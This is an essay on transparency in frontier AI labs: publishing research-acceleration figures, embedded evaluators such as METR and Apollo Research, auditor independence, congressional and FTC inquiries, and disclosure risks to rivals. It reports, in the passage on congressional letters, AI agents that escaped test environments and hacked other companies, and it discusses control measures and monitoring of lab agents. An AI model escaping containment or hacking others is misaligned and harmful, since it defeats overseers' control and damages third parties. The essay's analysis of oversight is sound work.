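The case for publishing figures is strongest when experts don't yet agree on how to interpret them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that calls for auditors to verify labs' safety are premature. Labs rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If auditors publish only their judgements, other researchers can't help develop those methods.

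The reaction to OpenAI's loss curve supports Cotra. Within two weeks, outsiders had questioned how OpenAI measured the loss and proposed their own explanations for its recent fall. They couldn't have done this if an auditor had announced only that OpenAI's pretraining was improving faster. But they still had to take the 13 data points on trust. Anthropic also decides which internal data to release in articles such as *When AI builds itself*, so outsiders can't tell what the unpublished data would have shown.

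Auditors can examine the underlying records. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the assessors chosen but argues that the agreements provide less access than Altman promised.

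OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump in September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

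An audit of internal controls might also reveal very little about progress. An auditor could confirm that a lab reviews its models before using them and still not measure how fast those models are improving. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, but it would first cover the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and alignment. If labs follow that advice, the public will learn more about safeguards than about the pace of research.

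Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them and publish the results. This would make the auditors' conclusions easier to interpret. If this approach were applied to research speed, a claim that AI had accelerated a lab's progress by less than a factor of 1.5 would be much more useful than a claim that the acceleration was under control. Apollo Research cautions that such evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if the lab ignores their findings.

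Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI labs, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR discloses that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff, and Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

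These objections affect how much an auditor's approval is worth. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's claim is false. If the auditor would reject 80% of false claims and no true ones, its approval lowers that chance to 8%. If it would reject only 20% of false claims because it lacks staff or independence, its approval lowers the chance only to 26%.

METR's later work suggests that Gyges was too pessimistic about METR's willingness to disagree. In November METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company said it had not reached. But Anthropic had stopped METR from examining how the company divided its computing power, as one would expect from Gyges's point about revocable authority.

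Compelling disclosure would remove the lab's veto, although some official requests have little force. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that 51 members of Congress signed letters in August asking the two companies how their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. A letter does not oblige a company to answer fully, though the members also called for hearings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, went further in October. It demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was presenting its stock market listing to investors, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

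Congress could also subpoena Anthropic, as Kelsey Piper proposes. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report and everything else Anthropic and Amodei know about the acceleration. A subpoena is more practical than most demands for transparency because Congress would know what to ask for. METR has already described the categories of evidence that Anthropic redacted, and a private version of the August Risk Report exists.

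A subpoena has two drawbacks as a replacement for papers. It obtains only documents that already exist, so it would not provide regular updates, and Congress might not publish what it receives. It could also discourage labs from being open. Anthropic is an easy target because it let METR assess it and describe what was missing. If Congress subpoenaed only Anthropic, other labs would have a reason to refuse similar assessments or put less in writing. Sending the same demand to every frontier lab would reduce that problem, and a law requiring regular figures would avoid it, but existing laws do not require labs to publish how much their research has accelerated.

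### When disclosure helps rivals

The main objection to these proposals is that a lab's rivals read what it publishes. Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about disclosing how a lab divides its computing power, which reveals both its resources and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many labs stopped publishing how much computing power they used for pretraining.

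The objection is much weaker for overall figures than for research details. A rival that learns only that Anthropic's pace has doubled does not know how to match it, though it may work harder for fear of falling behind.

Labs could delay publishing the figures until they are less useful to competitors, but outsiders would then learn about an acceleration long after it began. Suppose a lab's pace doubles on 1 January, it publishes quarterly figures with a six-month delay, and outsiders need two quarters of figures to distinguish the change from noise. The second quarter's figures come out at the end of December. By then the lab has made as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace.

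Labs could also publish ratios instead of levels, such as this year's rate of progress divided by last year's. Such a ratio hides the starting point. If a lab says its AI agents' share of its computing power has doubled, that share may have risen from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, and the second is far more important. Ratios can also reveal more than a lab intends. If rivals can estimate that a lab spends $1 billion a year on researchers and nearly all the rest of its budget on computing, they can infer from a capital share of 90% that its computing spending is about $9 billion.

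Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some figures in confidence and release only totals for the whole industry. That protects individual labs, but it can hide an acceleration at one of them. If one of six equally fast labs doubles its pace and the other five don't change, the total rises by only 17%.

The most protective option is to disclose only to officials. They could see exact, current figures, but the public would have to guess at those figures from officials' actions, as cryptographers did with the NSA's guidance. Officials might also lack the expertise to notice a misleading baseline. According to PulseAugur, METR's proposal includes intermediate options, such as sharing information with outside researchers or through a trusted intermediary. These would let more people check the figures, though each additional reader would make a leak more likely.

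The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes dealing with the rivalry itself by having the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly. As Cotra (2026) describes the plan in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could, roughly speaking, see anything that one AI researcher could see, including training code and experimental results. If one country objected to the other's research, the two could discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Outsiders would have better evidence than scientific papers ever gave them, but only if the two governments first agreed to limit the race that makes labs secretive.
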